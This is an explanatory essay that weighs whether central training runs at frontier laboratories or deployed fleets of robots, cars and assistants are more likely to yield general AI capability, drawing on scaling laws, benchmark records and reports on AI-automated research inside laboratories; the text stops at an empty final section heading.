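# Central training runs or deployed fleets: which route is more likely to produce general AI capability

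## The two routes and what separates them

General capability in artificial intelligence (AI) means competence across most tasks that people do, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system. Most writers call a system with that competence artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive and where it will come from. One proposed source is a central training run, in which one organisation trains one model on tightly linked computers, mostly before release. The other is deployed systems whose experience or skills somebody then combines. These may be networks of separately built services, or fleets of cars, robots or software assistants, where a fleet is many copies of one system running at the same time in different places.

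Which route produces general AI capability affects who is likely to develop it first. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. If central training runs are enough to produce general capability, few organisations can compete. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they are not enough, because AI companies have plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of anyone doing them, and only deployment will produce those records. On that view, a firm or government with data on real economic activity has more leverage than it realises. Reed offers no measurements to support this argument and warns readers about his "bombastic claims". Even if he is right, the leading laboratories may still develop general capability first. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews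 AI researchers, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that once models learn from their users, the best model attracts the most demanding work and learns the most from it.

The route also determines what a forecaster should watch. For central runs, the signs are spending on computing and the work that models do inside the laboratory. For fleets, they are the number of copies in use, whether customers let the provider train on data from that use, and how quickly the provider then updates the copies. For networks of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for tasks that the group routinely solves but no member can solve alone. It calls general capability that arises this way "patchwork AGI".

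It is harder to predict from the route how suddenly general capability would arrive. A laboratory can hold a finished model for months before outsiders see it. According to Patel, Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Customers see a fleet improve as they use it, so one would expect a more gradual arrival. But Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), also thought a model that could learn on the job and merge the lessons of all its copies might become superintelligent quite rapidly, even without further progress in algorithms. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both speeds in a network. Skills may accumulate slowly, or somebody may introduce a better system for assigning tasks and the whole network's capability may jump, possibly without anyone recognising it at the time.

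### Four meanings of "centralised"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four separate questions as one: where the computing for training takes place, where the experience comes from, whether the capability sits in one model or only in many models together, and who owns the result.

One robot experiment gathered experience across a fleet but kept the computing, the model and the model's ownership as central as in any laboratory. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. According to the robotics company's own account, AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying*, each robot uploads its attempts to a shared store. One central learner trains on them together with older data and periodically sends an updated model back to every robot.

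The table places nine cases on the four axes. Several are proposals more than running systems. One of these is Comprehensive AI Services, a model from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) in which general capability arises from a growing set of task-focused services.

| Case | Computing for training | Source of experience | Where the capability sits | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
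| Large training runs at frontier laboratories | One organisation's data centres | Existing text, images and code, plus exercises built for training | One model | The laboratory |
| AI research automated inside one laboratory | One organisation's data centres | Experiments that AI systems run inside the laboratory | One line of models, working as many copies | The laboratory |
| One model trained across the internet | Many sites with ordinary connections | Mostly the same kinds of data as a central run | One model | Varies: a company, the contributors or the public |
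| Comprehensive AI Services | Many developers | Each service's own task, and the work of building services | Many services | Many owners |
| Networks of specialised agents | Many developers | Each agent's own training and tools | The network as a whole | Many owners, with none for the whole |
| Driving fleets | The company's data centres | Cars on public roads, plus simulation | One driving system per company | The company |
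| Robot fleets that share one policy | One central learner | Robots at work, plus human demonstrations and corrections | One policy | The company |
| Coding assistants and chatbots that learn from users | The provider's data centres | Users' sessions | One model, or a few, per provider | The provider |
| Copies that learn on the job and pool what they learn | Probably the provider's data centres | Every workplace that employs a copy | One pooled model, perhaps with a version per customer | Probably the provider |

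The driving, robot and assistant fleets differ from a central training run mainly in where they get their experience. Only the service and agent-network cases clearly spread the capability across many models and owners. Training across the internet is nearly the reverse of a robot fleet, since it distributes the computers but keeps a single model.

The distributed cases also depend on central training more than the table shows. The AGIBOT robots started with a model that had already learned from a large stock of recorded data. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may all be copies of a single base model, the broadly trained model that developers adapt into a product, an agent or a robot's controls. A fleet's good results may therefore come partly from the model it started with. Wang and colleagues measured what the fleet added on their eight tasks by comparing the robots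 before and after. But because they started from the pretrained model, their result doesn't show what a fleet could achieve without one.

### How a model learns, and from what

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of those connections are the model's weights, and they store what the model has learned. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Because weights are easy to copy, the same update can improve one robot or a thousand.

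Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model learns to predict parts of a very large body of existing material, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further for particular uses, a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Post-training is also the stage where developers can most naturally use experience from a fleet.

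One form of it is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a reward based on the outcome, and shifts its weights towards actions that earned more. In the AGIBOT experiment the reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so a robot that spent several minutes making a pot of tea received a single number. The robot was improving its policy, the learned rule a robot or agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

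On-policy data is experience generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. It is valuable because it contains the current version's mistakes rather than those of a predecessor or a human demonstrator, but it becomes outdated each time the model is updated. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a method that can reuse old attempts alongside new ones, since methods that depend on fresh data take up a lot of time on real robots. A fleet running the latest version produces on-policy data as it works, but a laboratory can also generate it by setting the model exercises in a data centre.

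The choice between the two routes probably depends mainly on whether those exercises can replace deployment. Simulation, in which software stands in for the world, is cheap and works well where the rules are known and a program can check the result, as in chess. Reed has two objections to relying on it elsewhere. First, a laboratory cannot tell whether its model is improving at a skill if it can measure that skill only with an imperfect test. He cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the coding submissions that automatic graders had accepted. Second, some information does not exist until someone acts. Nobody can simulate what customers will prefer, for example, if the customers have yet to find out. Better graders could probably reduce the first problem. The second is harder to escape, but it applies to tasks whose success depends on other people's reactions, and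 much of science, mathematics and engineering depends on them less.

Learning within a session also differs from changing the weights. A model can use whatever is in front of it, so a user who corrects the first few paragraphs of a draft may get a better next paragraph, but the weights stay the same. Written notes can carry some of the lesson into later sessions, though Patel doubts that they carry enough. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and handing the next pupil a page of notes, and he thinks no page would be good enough. He has seen a milder version of this problem with a coding assistant, which undid an improvement they had worked out together because the reason for it had dropped out of the summary. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after release, beyond what fits in a session or in notes. Combining what separate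 copies have learned is a further step.

How much this matters is disputed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's 2025 essay that for most useful tasks, the main obstacle was not the models' inability to learn on the job, and that they were often poor agents or confused. If he is right, better central training would have removed much of the obstacle without any fleet.

### Diminishing returns, and why the tail matters

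More experience helps less and less. The usual way to describe this is a power law:

error = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of experience, a sets the starting level and b sets how steeply the error falls. Each tenfold increase in n cuts the error by the same fraction. Suppose every copy in a fleet contributes the same amount of experience, b is 0.3, and a fleet of 1,000 copies has an error rate of 20%. Then 10,000 copies bring it to about 10%, 100,000 to 5%, and a million to 2.5%. The first 9,000 extra copies cut the error by ten percentage points and the last 900,000 cut it by two and a half, so each copy in the last group reduces the error by about one four-hundredth as much as each copy in the first.

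An exponent of 0.3 is near the favourable end of the range that researchers at Baidu found. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data. Theory had mostly predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, but in practice it usually fell between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation it was about 0.128, which means that halving the error takes roughly 225 times as much data. At 0.07 it would take about 20,000 times as much. Better model designs lowered a but did not change b. The curve flattens at both ends, because a model with very little data is mostly guessing, and one with enough data approaches an error that more data cannot remove.

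Scaling laws for language models take a similar form, so diminishing returns do not by themselves favour either route. The comparison depends on the value of b for each route, and there is less evidence about b for fleets. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, would not be surprised to see a power law in the number of deployed copies, but he presents this as a guess. He asks whether the millionth AI consultant would come across anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

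A larger fleet might matter for some work because it meets rare situations more often. If any one copy has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a situation in a year, a fleet of 1,000 will wait a thousand years for it on average, while a fleet of a million should see it about once a year. The extra copies add almost nothing if the situation is harmless. But if it is a child running out from behind a lorry, average error is the wrong measure, since a few rare failures may account for most of the harm. Small improvements can also matter when a job requires error to fall below a threshold. A reader replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site expects research and physical jobs to have very long tails of rare situations, and sees a big difference between assisting a worker and fully replacing one. Reducing error from 2.5% to 1% looks trivial but could still decide whether a human has to be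 present.

### Reliability on chosen tasks and general capability

After training on their pooled experience, the AGIBOT robots succeeded in 95% of attempts on average across the eight tasks. This is good evidence of reliability on those tasks but weak evidence of general capability, because the robots had practised them. The grocery work did require the policy to handle varied items, so what it learned generalised to some extent. A real test of generality would try the same weights, with no further training, on a ninth task that nobody had prepared, then on many more unrelated to kitchens or shops.

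Reliability can be measured separately from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures. One of their consistency measures runs an agent several times on the same task, takes the share p of runs that succeed, and computes (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Conversely, a fairly weak system can be highly reliable within the limits of its job.

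People confuse broad competence with extensive practice on similar questions because both can raise a system's success rate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that enough training data can produce skill without implying any general ability to reason. A high score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two. Averaging scores across fields makes this harder, because a system that scores 60 out of 100 in each of two fields has the same average as one that scores 100 and 20. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes measures that limit how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under a geometric mean, for instance, the first system scores 60 and the second about 45.

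Better evidence of general capability is success on tasks held out of training, across many unrelated fields, with results reported for the weakest ones. How quickly a system learns new skills is also evidence. A more specific test for a fleet is whether an update built on one kind of work also improves the model at other kinds.

Definitions of AGI agree more on the need for breadth than on the details. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats intelligence as continuous and calls for systems that are both highly capable and highly general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. A graded scale is useful for comparing the two routes because a fleet might well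 move a system up one degree without taking it to the top.

The choice of definition can also affect which route looks more likely. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions confined to cognitive tasks appear to leave out physical ones such as locomotion. Under such a definition, robots and cars could contribute only indirectly. *Defining AI Agents* also sets out the view that real-world deployment should not be a criterion of AGI, since law or ethics may hold back a system that is technically ready. That view is reasonable, and it would let a laboratory meet the definition before releasing anything, while a system that learns its skills from deployment could not.

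## Large training runs at frontier laboratories

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that the model probably marks the onset of AGI, which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Outsiders can dispute whether Astra meets that definition, but there is little dispute that it came from a central training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model do what its developers intend. A laboratory does most of that work before release. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, calls it "almost" AGI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

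These models descend from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of text. It had 175 billion parameters (the network's weights). Users found that it could translate, answer questions and write simple code if they gave it a few examples, although nobody had trained it separately for these tasks.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of chess or speech into their programs. This helps for a while, but then a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He argued that a network learning to predict text picks up spelling and grammar early because they are common and easy. It can then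 improve only by learning harder things, such as facts, arithmetic and what a character in a story wants, so in his view a large enough network ends up learning those too.

Gwern's argument bears more directly on the choice between the two routes than Sutton's, because a car company that replaces its hand-written driving rules with a network trained on its customers' journeys is also following Sutton's advice. Gwern claims that text people have already written can teach a network most of what it needs. If that is right, developers don't have to wait for a deployed fleet.

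### A scaling law from 2022

A laboratory can usually afford to train a model of record size only once, so it has to decide beforehand how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

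Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow a little over threefold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and the much larger GPT-3 across a wide range of tests.

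They summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for its limited training text. Together they make up the reducible loss. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

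The constants that DeepMind published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the coloured dots in one of the paper's figures and found that the published curve did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected version implies about 20:

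L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Under this formula, if a laboratory divides its compute optimally between model size and training text, its reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.178 with the corrected constants. One run with three times the compute therefore has about 18% less reducible loss than a run of the original size (3^−0.178 ≈ 0.822), while three separate runs of the original size produce three models with the original loss. To halve the reducible loss, a laboratory would need about 49 times the compute.

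The 18% cut makes little difference to the total loss. At Chinchilla's budget, tripling the compute lowers the total from 1.974 to 1.946, because most of the loss is the part that no model can remove. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.3%, and a perfect predictor would reach only about 16.2%. If Gwern is right, though, the difficult and valuable skills lie in that remaining gap. The formula can't show whether this is true, because it predicts only the average loss and not the abilities that come with it.

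Both sets of constants are dated. They describe fairly small text models from 2022 and cover only the pretraining stage. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the basic guidance robust, but laboratories often have reasons to depart from it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Newer formulas also fit better. On one large collection of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting models larger than those used for fitting. The two formulas had almost the same error on much longer extrapolations, which are the kind needed to forecast AGI.

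### Why a run is hard to divide

During training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections for a model of Chinchilla's size is 140 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes to send one set, and three and a half years to send 100,000. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster, and many run in parallel. Some groups have trained models over ordinary connections by exchanging corrections less often, but the laboratories with the strongest models still invest in very large sites.

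A developer also pays for training only once, however many people use the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so the training cost per customer falls with each new customer. Anthropic gets two products from one run. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone. Three laboratories that each train a similar model pay three times for much the same result, which is the economic argument for having fewer laboratories.

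A third reason to keep a run together is transfer, meaning that practice at one skill improves another. If a developer splits the material among separate specialist models, the law model is never trained on the programming exercises that might have made its reasoning more careful. Fable 5.2 is an example of transfer, if Anthropic's account is right. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the model can control robots on tasks for which Anthropic never explicitly trained it. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most of the AI systems built specifically for robots. Alex Albert of Anthropic concluded that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too".

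I would want more evidence before agreeing, but the general reader can see the difficulty without any inside knowledge.

 

Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 27.6% on the same test. A jump that large between neighbouring versions suggests that Anthropic may have added related training, even if it left out these tasks. Nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. The robot was also simulated.

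### The record to November 2026

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models keep reaching the maximum score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines dozens of tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The table shows the index alongside what is publicly known about training compute. The compute figure for GPT-3 is calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

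| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | about 3 × 10^23 | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | not disclosed | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | about 4 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | not disclosed | 162.5 |

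Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It has risen again since the last row of the table. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can change scores by a few points between editions, but this gain is too large to be explained by recalculation. OpenAI has since released another model, which it presents as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

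A better test of generality is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into small interactive environments that it must work out for itself. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but that run used software with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard software it uses to compare developers. That is still a very large improvement on the best score six months earlier.

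Models have progressed less at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and the models struggled. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out later and may do better.

Training compute has grown about as fast as one would expect from the scores. It rose more than a thousandfold from GPT-3 to Grok 3, in under five years, or about 4.5-fold a year. Globaia gives a rate of fivefold a year since 2020, but the same page also gives a doubling time of nine months, which is only 2.5-fold a year and doesn't fit its total of 10,000-fold. Data centers have grown too. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts, or about a sixth of New York City's average power use.

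### How much of the gain came from size

Scores and compute rose together, but that doesn't show that larger runs caused most of the improvement. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, but it scored 12 points higher. They thought OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to spend on post-training a smaller model, and they expected GPT-6 to be larger again. In July 2025, Grok 3 was the most compute-intensive model known, but several models that had apparently used less compute, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, scored higher.

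The models o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use reasoning. Their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering, which takes more compute each time someone uses them. The effect of this training is unusually clear at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, which built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary V3. R1 came out within a month of V3 and scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. Frontier models without reasoning gained only about 6 points a year on Epoch's figures, so this one stage of training was worth roughly a year of their progress.

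Epoch AI's analysis of the index found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, at about the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Tillman (2026) likewise thinks the faster progress probably came from extra computing at the time of use, mostly through long chains of reasoning. The independent evaluator METR spent several months studying Anthropic from the inside. According to Globaia's summary of its November 2026 report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason and attributed most of the speedup to AI systems that help with the research.

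This evidence weakens the claim that size is what matters, but it gives much less support to the fleet route. Laboratories did the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1 in data centres, on problems they could set and check, without using experience from a fleet. A forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest pretraining run would have missed most of what happened after 2024, and would have done better to track how laboratories used all their compute.

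Model size probably still matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that larger open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) answer factual questions more accurately. It inferred from Claude Fable 5's high accuracy that the model could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public ones. Outsiders have to rely on clues like this because the leading laboratories no longer publish how much compute they use to train their models. No reliable public estimate exists for any of the strongest closed models of 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how much capability each further tenfold increase in compute adds.

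Open-weight models also limit how much of an advantage a giant run gives its owner. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026. The first closed model above that level, GPT-5.4 Pro, was released a little over four months earlier. Epoch reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A short lag doesn't prove that the leaders' spending was unnecessary. Followers can read about methods that others paid to discover, and some train on the leaders' outputs, so it is quite possible that Kimi K3 would not exist without the expensive runs.

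Although these training runs are centralized, most of their data comes from outside the laboratories. Millions of people wrote the text and code over decades, for other purposes. In that sense, pretraining already pools the experience of a very large number of separate workers, though these workers were human and had finished before training began. Laboratories add their own exercises and some feedback from users. The stock of existing writing grows slowly, so if models have absorbed most of what it can teach, further progress will depend on new experience, produced in a laboratory or elsewhere.

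### Merging the laboratories

If a larger run is better, a single enormous project might be better still. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Forethought, a research organisation, examined a joint project between governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and one of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty.

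Much of this debate is about safety and power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought found it very unclear whether combining the Western efforts would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess could be right whether or not a merged project would reach general capability sooner.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what a national project could do. Berg and Ho assumed that the United States would spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of its economy as at the peak of the Apollo programme, and would bring the private sector's chips under one organisation. They concluded that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is 500 times the compute of Grok 3, and about two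 years ahead of the trend. The project would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, nearly eight times the capacity of Colossus 2. Berg and Ho thought that new gas-fired power stations could supply that power.

Only part of that acceleration comes from merging. They estimate that merging alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which accounts for about a year of the acceleration. Under the 2022 scaling law, that increase in compute would cut reducible loss by 22% to 25%. The rest of the acceleration depends on money and government support, neither of which strictly requires a merger.

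Merging laboratories has a limited benefit. Suppose three equal laboratories merge and put all their compute into one run. If each was already going to increase its compute fivefold a year, each would have tripled it alone in log 3 / log 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. The merged project can therefore start its larger run about eight months early. This is a one-time gain, because its compute then grows no faster than before. If compute were only doubling each year, the merger would gain 19 months, so the case for merging gets stronger as growth slows.

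Even eight months is probably an overestimate. The figure is based on compute, but much of each year's progress comes from better methods, which a merger does not automatically bring forward. The three laboratories' chips are also in different places, so using them for one run would require building a new site or training across slow links. At 20 tokens per parameter, Berg and Ho's run would need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times what Chinchilla used. A merger would supply very few of these, because the laboratories have already collected much of the same public text. Berg and Ho also point out that a much larger run requires smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available. They suggest that this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected.

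Merging laboratories would pool their compute, but fewer teams would test different approaches. When OpenAI's researchers published a scaling law that recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger, other laboratories followed it, until a rival team at DeepMind checked it and found a better method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the change was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models at the scale of GPT-2, and four times for those at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. For a large model, one correction by a competitor was therefore worth more than pooling the compute of three equal laboratories. A single project could have run the same experiments, since none of the models in them was especially large. But its managers would have had to fund a challenge to a method that seemed to be working, with no competitor to expose the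 mistake if they didn't.

If a laboratory has a 20% chance of choosing the right new method in a given year, three that choose independently have a 49% chance that at least one of them will. Real laboratories copy each other, which makes their choices less independent but also spreads a discovery at one to the rest quickly. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead in Epoch's index passed from one laboratory to another. A merged project could try to keep the benefit of separate attempts by funding competing teams, but each team would take compute away from the single large run that was the reason for merging.

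On this evidence, merging the leading laboratories would probably bring general capability forward by a few months at most, and could delay it. An international project would start from a worse position if the American laboratories stayed out, since every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Merging would help more if power or money ran short and compute stopped growing fivefold a year, because separate laboratories could then no longer reach the scale of a merged run by waiting.

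## AI research automated inside one laboratory

A laboratory may be able to get more researchers by running more copies of its own model. If those copies can do the research that improves the next model, the laboratory might reach general capability with little outside help. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will soon grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems working to make themselves smarter. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, told Anthropic's staff in September 2023 that once AI could do all AI research, progress in software, by which he meant everything except extra computing, might become ten times faster. He guessed that software had driven about half of recent AI progress.

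These copies are also a fleet. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. But they work inside the laboratory, on its own problems. They mainly produce better methods, such as a faster training program, which the laboratory uses to train the next model, whereas a fleet of robots mainly supplies training data. The laboratory can also train on records of the agents' work. Reed, who is otherwise sceptical of this route, thinks Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer for coding.

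### Where the loop can stall

The loop starts with an idea, such as a new way of filtering the training data. An agent writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. If the change helps, the laboratory includes it in the next full training run, and the resulting model works on the next round of ideas.

Agents have taken over the coding step fastest. Engineers at Anthropic now commit about five times as many code changes each as they did six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, though the company's researchers warn that more code isn't necessarily better code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less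 as the other parts take up more of the total time. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 55% as long as before, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

Supervision also takes time. By August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees but spending about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the hours include the waiting, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for every hour an employee worked.

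Experiments need chips, however quickly the agents write code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips would have to ration experiments, so each extra researcher would add less. Nobody has a good measurement of how much less. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory that discovered them early would have to wait until it had built the data centres to use them.

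The comparison at the end of the loop is easy when the aim is a faster training program, because an agent can time the program, but much harder when the aim is better judgement about which research to do.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

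These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude produced the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the rating. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done, so a jump from 1% to 26% could come with a large or small increase in the pace of research.

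OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, humans still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because a system can reach a fixed standard without improving quickly.

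METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on speed. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to unreleased results, computing figures and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had sped up 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, which implies that AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. This fits Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of progress.

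The study has serious limitations. Anthropic cited confidentiality in removing most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, although it saw signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

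In informal polls on the company's messaging system, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That is hard to reconcile with the company progressing 1.9 times as fast, unless most of their gains are lost to review, waiting and chip shortages. The employees may also be overestimating. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

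### Whether the loop can sustain itself

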